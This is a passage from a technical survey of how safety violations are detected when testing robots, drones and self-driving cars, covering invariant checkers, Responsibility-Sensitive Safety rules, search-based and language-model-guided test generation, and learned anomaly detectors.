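System A was also the only system whose developers supplied a concrete safety specification. Half of its 22 invariant bugs broke complex rules, which involve a sequence of events or a state that the system must remember. An outsider would struggle to guess such rules from a manual. For ArduPilot, the testers took a speed limit from the public documentation. The 2 in 16 may therefore mean that ArduPilot rarely behaves unsafely without a software crash, or that the testers had few rules for catching it when it does. The study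 doesn't show which explanation is right, and System A differs from ArduPilot in many other ways.

The text and the table also disagree about some of the smaller systems. According to the text, invariant violations were every bug in System B and one of three in System C. The table lists one of two for B and four of eight for C. If the text is right about both, the total becomes 36 of 70, which is still about half.

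A more serious difficulty is that the team did not count bugs the same way for every system. For the mature systems, it counted each complete, diagnosed report that it sent to the developers. For the others, it estimated the number by counting a new bug whenever a failure came from a new combination of test scenario and altered field. If one missing check lets bad values through in three fields, the first method gives one bug and the second may give three. The percentages for different systems are therefore hard to compare, and the overall 51 per cent is best read as a rough figure.

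In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness* (2020), Katz, Hutchison and colleagues counted test inputs instead of bugs. On Fetch, only 6 per cent of the inputs that broke an invariant also made a program crash and leave a core dump, a file saved when a program crashes. On a research system called BenchMark Bot, the figure was 44 per cent. Yet in the count by Zizyte and colleagues, 8 of the 12 Fetch bugs could be detected without an invariant. The two studies may have used different rules, but one bug can also make many inputs fail, so counting failed runs will give a very different picture from counting defects.

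### What kind of comparison this is

A strength of the study by Zizyte and colleagues is that it applies both checks to the same runs, so any difference between their results comes from d in the detection formula, the chance that testers notice a fault when it shows. A software-crash check cannot detect a speeding vehicle whose programs all keep running, so d is zero and repeating the tests won't help. Two of the nine systems, the middleware D and the Niryo arm, had no software crashes, so a tester who checked only for crashes would have reported no bugs in either.

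But software crashes are a weak baseline. Anyone watching the simulator would have noticed the Niryo arm hit its own body, even without an invariant checker. A drone flying 13 per cent too fast on a diagonal is much harder to spot. The study doesn't report how many of the 38 bugs a tester would have caught by watching for collisions, which is the most important comparison for a vehicle test in which every run ends in a collision or an apparently normal finish.

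*Avis* (2021) describes a tool that makes the sensors of a simulated drone fail at chosen moments. With the open-source autopilot PX4, one gyroscope failure made the drone crash into the ground, and another, later in the flight, made it leave its intended route, which is called a fly-away. A compass failure before take-off kept the drone on the ground. A tester who looked only for collisions could have missed the fly-away and the failed take-off.

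The checkers were also used only for testing. They read logs and never changed a command, so they couldn't mask a fault or affect the rest of a run. The counts therefore support using monitors, and cages that only observe, but they don't measure what testers would find with a cage in control.

Zizyte and colleagues also do not report how many alarms were false. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a rule from the designers of BenchMark Bot required at least five messages per second, while the code aimed for one. Normal behaviour therefore raised false alarms every time, and the researchers changed the rule. They also found a real fault in which bad map data could corrupt the program's memory. The invariants missed it unless the corruption was severe enough to crash the program.

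### Whether injected faults are realistic

Developers can dismiss a bug because the input that triggers it, such as a joint angle of minus infinity, seems implausible. This happened when Hutchison and colleagues reported that a robot arm would accept an unlimited negative angle and could hit its own base. A few weeks later, the developers accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, badly damaging an expensive tool at the end of the arm. They then fixed the bug.

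One anecdote doesn't prove that injected faults are realistic in general. To address this, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (2020), worked backwards from a failure inside one module. They derived a rule for the inputs that caused it, then searched for external inputs that would produce those internal values. On the Husky, a four-wheeled rover, bad map updates crashed the navigation program. They traced this to ordinary-looking destinations in a narrow strip of the map. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 tests for a 90 per cent chance of hitting that strip.

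However, they had first modified the rover's software to use the map updates. In the original version, which didn't use them, no outside input could trigger the fault. So the method can separate urgent bugs from harmless ones, but this example doesn't show that the Husky was at risk.

Simple conditions were enough to trigger most of the bugs. Hutchison and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the bugs in their data needed only one bad value in one field of one message, which a failing sensor or a loose cable could plausibly produce. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires both fault injection and monitoring during operation but doesn't require developers to combine them. Zizyte and colleagues argue that developers should combine them, because they can then use the monitor to check whether the safety goals still hold when something goes wrong.

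### Evidence from 2026

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes fault injection as a frequent addition to long simulations and real-world trials. But a short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison between the number of invariant bugs and the number of software crashes, so the figures above come from software that is at least five years old.

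In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) injected false satellite positions into a ground vehicle that follows another in a convoy. They scored each run against a fault-free run, using measures such as how far the vehicle left its path, how much it exceeded its speed and how jerkily it moved. These scores let testers tell a clean finish from one that the vehicle barely managed, which a fixed limit may not do. Position errors as small as 1.1 metres caused failure when the error also grew by 0.1 metres per second. Their search found many more conditions that cause failures than random injection did, but they didn't compare different oracles.

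False alarms still take expert time. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports 11 candidate faults from automated tests of a drone system. A researcher and the system's lead architect reviewed the flight logs and confirmed seven as faults of the expected kind and one as a fault in the PX4 autopilot. Some of the others were false alarms, because the test's rules distinguished between several flight modes that PX4 reports as one. The researchers corrected the rules.

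*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) comes closest to addressing which defects a check for software crashes would miss. It tests whether AI models can repair 33 real defects in Nav2, a widely used robot navigation package. The main criterion is the robot's behavior for 27 of the defects and whether the programs keep running for the other 6. Tuzikov chose defects that produce a visible difference in simulation, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is. They do show that a recent navigation package has many faults that leave its programs running.

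Tuzikov also tested how reliable rules about behaviour are. For 11 of the defects, he wrote fake repairs that suppress the failure without fixing the fault, much as a safety cage would if it didn't log its interventions. The benchmark's checks accepted all 11. A statistical comparison of the same recordings with those of a correct repair rejected 4 of the fake repairs and none of the 5 genuine repairs in the test. A looser threshold rejected 7 of the fake repairs but also one genuine repair.

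The rest escaped detection because the recordings didn't contain the difference. In one case, setting a parameter to zero made the robot's localisation program divide by zero. The fake repair accepted any new setting, reported success and stored the number in a variable that no code read. The program therefore ignored even legitimate changes to the setting, but the robot drove no differently, so no rule about its movements could have exposed the fault. Testers would have had to record the value the program was using.

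## Simulation tests that search for broken safety rules

The fault-injection studies used invariant checkers to evaluate runs that testers had already chosen. In a simulator, testers can also use a safety rule to choose the next run. They run a scenario, measure how close the vehicle came to breaking the rule, change the scenario in a way that may bring the vehicle closer, and repeat until it breaks the rule or time runs out.

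### How a rule becomes a score

Researchers call this closeness the margin, or robustness. The margin is positive if the vehicle kept the rule and negative if the vehicle broke it. For the rule "the gap must never drop below 10 metres", the margin of a run is its smallest gap minus 10 metres.

In an invented example, the car under test drives 40 metres behind another car, and both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The front car brakes to a standstill. The car under test brakes at 6 metres per second squared, starting one second after the front car starts braking. The testers vary only how hard the front car brakes.

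| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Margin (m) | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.0 | +24.0 | no |
| 5 | 25.4 | +15.4 | no |
| 6 | 15.0 | +5.0 | no |
| 7 | 7.6 | −2.4 | no |

The margin shrinks at each step, so the tester can tell which change makes the scenario more dangerous. A tester who checks only for crashes sees none in the four runs and has no reason to try harder braking next. The fourth run breaks the rule although the cars stay more than 7 metres apart. If the testers keep increasing the braking, the cars collide when it reaches 9 metres per second squared.

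In practice, a search program changes many settings at once, such as the starting positions, speeds and paths of several cars. It can get stuck at a scenario where every small change increases the margin, even though a much more dangerous scenario exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common search method, reduces this risk by occasionally accepting a change that increases the margin.

Some rules combine several conditions. Suppose a car counts as too close only if it is less than 10 metres away lengthwise and less than 1 metre sideways. A car 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side has margins of −7 and +3. The cars are safe as long as either distance is large enough, so the program takes the larger number, +3. It does this at every moment of the run and uses the smallest result as the score.

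A search can raise p in the detection formula by choosing harder scenarios, in which a fault is more likely to show, while a better rule can raise d by helping testers notice the fault. The formula is only a rough guide here because each run in a search depends on the ones before it. To measure what a rule contributes, researchers can apply two rules to the same runs. To measure what a search contributes, they can apply one rule to two sets of runs generated in different ways, though few studies make either comparison.

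### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed minimum gap of 10 metres between cars is too strict in a traffic jam and too lax on a motorway. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules whose limits depend on speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the car-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They based it on five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly". They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

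For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B))

- v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car must apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

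The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward while it stops. With both cars at 25 metres per second, a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the safe gap is 25 + 1 + 60.8 − 39.1, or about 47.7 metres. By this standard, the 40-metre gap in the earlier example was too short before anyone braked.

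Under RSS, a short gap creates a dangerous situation, but the rear car breaks the rules only if it then fails to make a "proper response". During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If another driver cuts in and the car under test brakes as required, it has kept the rules even if the two cars touch. An RSS violation is therefore better evidence about the car under test than a small gap, which another driver's mistake may have caused.

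Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a set limit, B. Setting B very high would cover more cases, but the rear car would have to treat every moving car as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. The researchers want regulators to set such values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that formally verifies the RSS rules, models oncoming cars as a separate case because both cars are then responsible for avoiding a collision. More generally, the range of values that a built-in check accepts may not match the physically safe range.

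### The same runs under two rules

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, tested a simulated car in ten-second runs on a straight, three-lane highway with two other cars that moved at random. They wrote the RSS rules in a formal logic so that a program could compute by what margin each run kept or broke them. For comparison, they also wrote a simple distance rule. A run breaks this rule if another car comes closer than fixed limits both lengthwise and sideways.

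They judged three sets of runs by both the distance rule and RSS. They generated one set at random, one with a search that tried to shrink the margin to the distance rule, and one with a search that tried to shrink the margin to RSS.

| Source of the scenarios | Runs | Broke the distance rule | Broke RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 229 (23%) |
| Search guided by the distance rule | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 594 (59%) |
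| Search guided by RSS | 350 | 300 (86%) | 58 (17%) |

(The number 594 appears twice, but the breakdowns in the paper show that these are separate counts.)

Of the 1,000 random runs, 210 broke both rules, 384 broke only the distance rule and 19 broke only RSS. The researchers consider the 384 uninformative, because the car under test responded properly in them, and the 19 worth investigating, because they were potentially dangerous even though no car came within the fixed limits. If RSS is the right standard, a tester with only the distance rule would have missed 19 of the 229 relevant runs, or 8 per cent. That tester would also have had to open 594 recordings to find the other 210, a precision of 35 per cent. In this experiment, RSS mostly saved testers from checking irrelevant runs and revealed only a few relevant runs that the distance rule missed.

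RSS also gives testers a clue to what went wrong. In 135 of the 229 runs, the worst breach was sideways movement that the rules did not allow. In 36 it was braking too gently, and in 33 it was accelerating too hard. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the car braked when it detected the vehicle ahead, but it had accelerated more than RSS permits during the half-second allowed for its response.

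These results depend on the values in the formula, and some of the printed values are odd. The researchers list 4 metres per second squared for b and only 2.5 for B, whereas the original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. With the other listed values, the formula gives a safe gap of zero for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), so cars driving bumper to bumper would count as safely spaced. If the experiment used the values as printed, the car under test may have kept the rules in some of the 384 runs only because the rules were so easy to meet.

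In the table, 23 per cent of runs chosen at random broke RSS. A search guided by the distance rule raised that share to 59 per cent, while a search guided by RSS itself lowered it to 17 per cent. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck may have played a part, but the results suggest that a good rule for judging runs may be a poor one for choosing them. One possible reason is that the distance shrinks steadily as the cars start closer together, while a car that keeps responding properly may get much the same RSS score in easy and hard scenarios.

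RSS was a better guide in an earlier study of a pedestrian crossing. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained a program by trial and reward to cause collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian. The program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings, and the reward favoured likely events. The researchers trained one version with a reward for any collision and another with a reward only for collisions in which the car had already broken RSS. They then sampled 1,000 sequences of events from each version and kept those that ended in a collision.

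With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly at some point before every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, which can teach an engineer more than the earlier example, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it.

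The search method stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of adding the rule to the score. But the researchers also used RSS to decide which collisions were the car's fault, so some of the improvement was inevitable. They tested only one car and one pedestrian at one crossing, and did not count how many separate faults caused the collisions.

### The distance rule in the drone competitions

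Since 2024, researchers have held competitions for programs that generate drone tests. The programs test PX4-Avoidance, software that runs on top of the PX4 autopilot and steers a drone around obstacles. Each program places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres, and a simulated drone then flies a fixed mission through the area.

The oracle uses the smallest distance between the drone and any obstacle. As Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, describe the rules, a flight earns 5 points if that distance is below 0.25 metres, 2 points from 0.25 to 1 metre, 1 point from 1 to 1.5 metres, and nothing beyond that. The drone flies every test three times because its path can differ between simulations of the same scenario. The score of a test is then

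score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × average flight time in minutes)

Suppose a test has two obstacles, its three flights take four minutes each, and the smallest distances are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 metres. The flights earn 5, 2 and 1 points, an average of 2.67, so the score is 26.7 divided by 16, or about 1.7. With one obstacle, the same flights would score four times as much. The formula favours short, simple tests, which are also easier for developers to analyse.

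The competition rule counts a flight that passes 1.2 metres from a wall as a near miss, even if the drone then completes its mission. A collision and a pass at 0.2 metres both earn 5 points, so the total score doesn't show how many tests ended in a crash. The score also relies on near misses indicating real danger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt this for self-driving cars, where they expect near-accidents to stop being linked to accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

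Some test generators rely on knowledge of how the drone plans its path. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes one that uses two obstacles to force the drone into an S-shaped path. The first blocks the direct route. The second is 1.75 times as long and stands at right angles to the first. It is close enough to keep the drone near the first obstacle but leaves enough room for the drone to find a way through. The generator estimates the drone's path with a simple simulator before running a slower, realistic simulation.

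Shrinah and colleagues replaced that hand-built simulator with a small neural network that predicts the smallest distance from the positions and sizes of the obstacles. Without this guidance, 265 of 2,716 tests (about 10 per cent) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. With it, 375 of 900 tests (42 per cent) did. Both figures use the same distance rule, but the guided search may not explain the whole difference, because the unguided tests used a single straight mission while the guided ones used three more complicated competition missions.

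Under the 2026 competition rules, the guided tests had the most varied obstacle layouts of the entries compared, but their flight paths were among the least varied. Many of the 375 tests may therefore have triggered the same behaviour in slightly different surroundings. The study doesn't group them by cause.

### Adding a language model to the search

SaFliTe is an add-on for existing test generators that uses a large language model to guess which tests are likely to break a safety rule. In *SAFLITE*, Zhu, Skapars and colleagues (2024) give the model the rule in words, the drone's current state and several candidate tests. The model explains what each candidate would do to the drone and rates it from 0 to 10. The generator then simulates the highest-rated candidates. The model uses a description, not a calculated margin, to predict how close the drone will get to an unsafe state.

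The researchers added SaFliTe, with the model GPT-3.5, to three generators from the drone competition and ran them on six missions. They counted the tests in which the drone hit an obstacle or came within 1.5 metres of one.

| Generator | Violating tests without SaFliTe | With SaFliTe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion-UAV | 29 | 97 | 234.5% |
| CAMBA | 33 | 44 | 33.3% |
| TUMB | 73 | 86 | 17.8% |

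Both columns use the same rule and missions, so comparing them can measure what the guidance adds. The table doesn't separate near misses from collisions, so we can't tell from it what the distance rule adds over a check for crashes.

The largest increase, DeepHyperion-UAV's, is also uneven across missions. Two missions account for 42 of its 68 extra tests. On one of those, the count rose from 0 to 25, while on another mission it did not change. The researchers think CAMBA and TUMB gained less because they change each test only slightly, so the model receives near-identical candidates and rates them all alike. They report only one count per mission for each version, so it is unclear how much the counts would vary if they repeated the experiment.

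Some of the gain from using a language model to guide test generation may have had nothing to do with the model's judgement. When the researchers asked several models to separate 117 flight logs into problem flights and normal flights, Llama-2-7B classified 47 per cent correctly, about as good as guessing, and GPT-3.5 classified 69 per cent correctly. Yet when Llama-2-7B guided DeepHyperion-UAV, the number of violating tests doubled, from 29 to 58. Judging obstacles against a precise distance rule may be easier than recognising a vaguely defined "problem" in a log. But the researchers don't report a control that picked candidates at random, which would have helped show how much the model's judgement contributed.

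A separate experiment combined SaFliTe with PGFuzz, a tool that tests autopilots against written safety policies. Both PGFuzz alone and the combination found that a drone that should have been hovering could fly off while its software remained in Hold mode. A check for crashes would have missed this behaviour because the drone hit nothing. The combination needed 126 rounds to find it, compared with 269 for PGFuzz alone.

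### Rules without a margin

Some rules give only a yes or no, so they can't guide a search. Testers can still use them to judge runs chosen at random or from a list of situations.

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, did this for a simulated drone that surveys a mine. They described each situation by five yes-or-no features, such as whether there was an obstacle on the path and whether the mine was dark. This gives 32 combinations, and the program picks among them at random. During each flight, a monitor checks that the drone doesn't collide with anything and that it slows down when it detects a person nearby. The monitor logs the time and position of any violation.

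To check the monitor, the researchers deliberately introduced three faults. When they delayed the detection of people by three seconds, the drone failed to slow down. When they fed it a false collision warning every 20 seconds, it hit a wall. When they changed the distance at which it counted a waypoint as reached, it went off course and crashed. The monitor logged a violation each time, but only the delayed detection needed the extra rule, because any tester would have noticed the two collisions.

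The drone also hit a bar in total darkness without a seeded fault. This may be a useful discovery about its operational design domain, but it also means a violation after a seeded fault doesn't prove that the fault caused it. The study uses only one rule and one way of choosing situations, so it can't separate their contributions.

The tool SaFUZZ produced the 11 candidate drone faults in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. It tests for incorrect changes of flight state, such as a drone failing to land when ordered to. In each test, the simulated drone flies until it reaches a chosen state, such as take-off. After a random delay, SaFUZZ injects an event, such as the pilot taking manual control. A decision tree then determines whether the drone reacted correctly.

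Many existing oracles check only whether a drone finishes its mission on time and stays near the planned path. A drone that ignores a pilot's order to abandon the mission and completes the route as planned would pass these checks, despite a potentially dangerous failure.

SaFUZZ ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, and 77 of them failed. After finding a failure, it ran more tests under similar conditions to narrow down the cause. For example, the drone sometimes ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. It ignored the pilot in all 20 tests with a delay of up to 1 second, in 65 per cent of those with a delay of 1 to 5 seconds, and in none with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. From this pattern, the researchers learned that the pilot's command took effect reliably only after the autopilot had switched to its autonomous flight mode.

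The researchers ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the software from January 2024 and compared the results with what the developers had found by July 2025. In those 18 months, the developers ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights but found only one of the eight real faults. This suggests that SaFUZZ reveals problems that ordinary testing misses. The comparison doesn't show whether the decision tree or the large number of carefully timed tests accounts for the difference, because nobody applied the decision tree to the developers' flights or judged the SaFUZZ runs by a simpler rule. The researchers identified the developers' discoveries from keywords in code changes, issue reports and the lead architect's recollection, so they may have missed some.

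Six of the faults were safe enough to try on a physical drone, and four of them appeared there too. In one flight, the drone switched back and forth between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two faults both involved a geofence, which the researchers suspect the simulator models poorly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of a similar problem with cars. A simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving program may not do so for the next, because the new program might do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones. Searching for the smallest margin may add to this problem, since it leads testers towards extreme scenarios that the simulator's makers are less likely to have checked against reality.

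## Learned anomaly detectors in simulated driving and flight

Most of the checks described so far need someone to write a safety rule first. A program can instead learn from recorded runs what normal driving or flying looks like, and raise an alarm when a new run looks different. Such anomalies are not always dangerous, so a tester has to know how often the alarms point to a real problem.

### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

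A common detector of this kind is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Its encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. A few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network relies on patterns that recur in its training data. A network trained only on normal runs usually rebuilds normal data well and unusual data badly.

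The mismatch between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. For n readings x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values y₁ to yₙ, a common measure is the average squared difference:

error = ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n

In an invented example, a drone reports its heading five times in a few seconds, in degrees to either side of its average direction. On a steady flight the headings are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the network reconstructs them as −1.5, −1, 0, 1 and 1.5. The mean squared error is 0.1, because two of the five values are off by half a degree. On another flight the drone swings between headings of 20, −25, 30, −35 and 10. The training data contained no such swings, and the network reconstructs the headings as 5, −5, 5, −5 and 0, which gives an error of 450.

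Engineers set the threshold by looking at the errors on normal data. If almost none exceeds 5, they might choose 10, and then the second flight raises an alarm and the first doesn't. This procedure doesn't take danger into account, so a drone that safely turns on the spot to film a panorama would also raise an alarm if no training flight included that maneuver.

### A detector for hesitant drones

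*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Superialist, an autoencoder for PX4-Avoidance, the obstacle-avoidance software also tested in the drone competitions. Superialist looks for "decision uncertainty", defined as the likelihood that the control system gives inconsistent or contradictory movement instructions within a short time. For example, a drone facing two boxes might head for the gap between them, turn away and turn back before settling on a route.

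The researchers' search program kept one box fixed while it moved, resized and rotated a second one to bring the drone close to both. It also favoured layouts in which the drone's path varied between runs of the same test. It ran each test nine times and produced about 5,000 simulated flights.

The main results come from far fewer flights. The researchers chose the most varied of six sets, which contained 956 flights. They used 767 to train the autoencoder and kept 189 for evaluation. To the evaluation set they added 542 flights from an earlier study that used a different version of the search, for a total of 731.

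PX4-Avoidance steers the drone by sending it control waypoints, each with a position and a heading. Superialist uses only the heading, which proved the most reliable sign of hesitation. The simulated drone has a single forward-facing camera, so it has to turn to look for a way through. Including positions as well made the network overfit the training flights. A drone with cameras on all sides would have less reason to turn, so the same detector might not work on it.

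Each input contains 25 headings over 5 seconds. The researchers subtracted the average heading so that the compass direction doesn't matter. They also removed the artificial jump that occurs when a heading passes 180 degrees. For example, a drone at 175 degrees that turns by another 10 arrives at −175, which looks like a turn of 350 degrees.

The training flights included crashes, and the researchers wanted to train Superialist on normal flying without labelling every flight by hand. They kept only the 17,191 windows, out of 37,810, after which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from any obstacle for 50 seconds. Superialist receives no distances when it runs, but it learned what is normal from data selected by distance to obstacles.

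A planned turn at a mission point also briefly raises the error. To avoid an alarm at every turn, the researchers averaged the error over four successive windows, which overlap by half and together span 12.5 seconds. If a turn gives errors of 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the average is 0.26, which is below their alarm threshold of 0.3. Steady hesitation with an error of 0.4 in every window exceeds the threshold and triggers an alarm.

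### Unstable flights and dangerous ones

Three of the researchers separately labelled each of the 731 flights as safe or unsafe, and as certain or uncertain, and the majority decided each label. They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 1 to 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. They labelled it uncertain if the drone moved erratically at any point. An occasional change of direction when the drone first detected an obstacle didn't count as erratic.

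| Label | First dataset (189 flights) | Second dataset (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and uncertain | 16 | 123 |
| Unsafe but certain | 9 | 15 |
| Safe but uncertain | 16 | 43 |
| Safe and certain | 148 | 361 |

In the first dataset, 64 per cent of the unsafe flights showed uncertainty, and 50 per cent of the uncertain flights were unsafe. In the second, the figures were 89 and 74 per cent. The figures for the first dataset are rough. The researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for the 50 per cent figure runs from 34 to 66 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 189 flights come from only 21 obstacle layouts, and repeated flights through the same layout tend to have similar outcomes.

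Superialist had to reproduce these labels from the headings alone.

| What the alarm should indicate | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncertain flight | First | 90% | 84% |
| An uncertain flight | Second | 96% | 93% |
| An unsafe flight | First | 43% | 52% |
| An unsafe flight | Second | 74% | 87% |

The first alarm came on average 50.2 seconds before the drone was within 1 metre of an obstacle in the first dataset, and 42.4 seconds before in the second. The drone was still about 3.5 metres away when the alarm came. The warning time varied a lot between flights. In one, the alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off and the drone reached the unsafe area at about 300 seconds. In another, the alarm came at about 50 seconds and the drone crashed at about 90.

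Superialist detects unstable flight better than danger because it has no information about the obstacles. Two flights with identical headings get identical scores, even if one drone passes 4 metres from a box and the other hits it. In the first dataset, only 50 per cent of uncertain flights were unsafe and 64 per cent of unsafe flights were uncertain, so even a perfect detector of uncertainty would have had only that precision and recall for unsafe flights. In the second dataset, Superialist's precision of 74 per cent equals that of a perfect uncertainty detector. To do much better, it would need other information, and Khatiri and colleagues suggest the drone's speed or readings from inside the avoidance software.

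The alarms still help testers find unsafe flights. In the first dataset, 13 per cent of all flights were unsafe, compared with 43 per cent of those with an alarm. In the second, the figures were 25 and 74 per cent. In both, a flight with an alarm was about three times as likely to be unsafe as one chosen at random.

### When driving networks disagree

A detector can also use the driving network itself. In a deep ensemble, several copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, each propose a steering angle for the same camera image. If five copies propose 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 degrees, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.5 degrees. If they propose −10, 2, 15, −4 and 8 degrees, it is nearly 9 degrees, and their training probably didn't prepare them for that image. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which it runs many times on each image,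 switching off a few randomly chosen neurons each time.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both methods on a simulated car whose network had learned from human driving in sunny weather how to stay on the road. They used recordings with 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some failures happened in extreme weather or at night, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and others in sunshine after a defect was deliberately introduced into the driving network.

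The researchers compared the methods with two older detectors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle is an autoencoder that rebuilds the camera images, and ThirdEye uses heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced the steering. The table gives precision and then recall, averaged over alarms 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the failure.

| Detector | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Defective network |
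|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% |
| ThirdEye | 19%, 94% | 12%, 75% | 43%, 95% |
| Dropout, 32 repeats | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% |

SelfOracle's row shows the main weakness of checking only the input. It predicted 95 per cent of the failures in extreme weather, where the images looked strange, but only 57 per cent of those that a defective network caused in ordinary sunshine, where the images were familiar. At 3 seconds before the failure, the second figure was 41 per cent. The sunshine failures came from the software, which is what a tester is trying to examine.

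According to the abstract, the ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. But in extreme weather, more than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false. The paper counted false alarms in normal sunny drives according to one passage, and in abnormal conditions according to another. If the first passage is right, an alarm in fog that the car handled well never counted as false, so the precision figures leave out the mistake a novelty detector is most likely to make.

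The result for defective networks also needs careful interpretation. Grewal and colleagues trained new, sound networks for their ensembles and seem to have run them on images from earlier drives. If so, the ensemble's disagreement can't have come from the defective network's own uncertainty. More likely, the defective network let the car drift into an unusual position on the road, and the sound networks produced different corrections for that position.

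In all 265 failures the car left the track, which any tester would have noticed, so d in the detection formula was already 1. The study measures how well an alarm predicts a visible failure. That matters for a car that has to hand over to a human driver in time, but the study doesn't show that the alarm exposes faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Anomalies in how the programs run

In 2020, Katz and colleagues came closer to answering that question by comparing their detector with hand-written invariants and a check for software crashes on the same runs. Their detector measures how the robot's programs execute rather than what the robot does. For example, it measures how much processor time and memory the programs use or how many instructions they carry out.

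They didn't use an autoencoder. They ran each robot many times on normal input and let a program sort the runs into clusters, groups with similar readings. A new run then gets the score

score = distance to the cluster's centre / average distance of that cluster's own runs

If the normal runs in a cluster lie 10 units from its centre on average and a new run lies 25 units away, the new run's score is 2.5. The detector computes this score for every cluster and keeps the lowest, so a run counts as normal if it fits any of the robot's usual modes. The researchers raised an alarm for scores above 1, which is strict because some of the normal runs that formed a cluster will usually lie further from its centre than the average.

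They tried three sets of readings in simulation on BenchMark Bot and the warehouse robot Fetch. The best set came from a tool they wrote, which counts instructions and memory operations. With these readings, the detector flagged every run on BenchMark Bot that broke an invariant and no others. On Fetch it flagged half of the runs that broke an invariant, and a quarter of its alarms were false. The crash check caught 44 per cent of the violations on BenchMark Bot and 6 per cent on Fetch. With readings of processor time and memory alone, the detector did no better than the crash check on BenchMark Bot and caught only 11 per cent of violations on Fetch.

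None of the tools recorded the values the programs calculated. A program may carry out the same instructions whether it computes a speed of 3 or 30, so the detector can miss a speed limit violation. The researchers give this as one reason the detector missed violations on Fetch.

The most useful result came from BenchMark Bot, where 45 per cent of the alarms from a standard memory-checking tool counted as false because they matched no broken invariant. When the researchers examined the altered inputs behind these alarms, they traced all of them to the fault in which bad map data can corrupt the program's memory. The precision figure was therefore too low, and the tool had found a defect for which nobody had written a rule.

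### Choosing a threshold from unsafe examples

Engineers set an autoencoder's threshold partly by guesswork, and they get no figure for how many problems the detector will miss. If they have examples of unsafe runs, a method called conformal prediction provides that figure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is not yet known.

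In the simulation, the pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way. The aircraft's properties vary slightly from run to run. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should raise an alarm at least 0.25 seconds before that.

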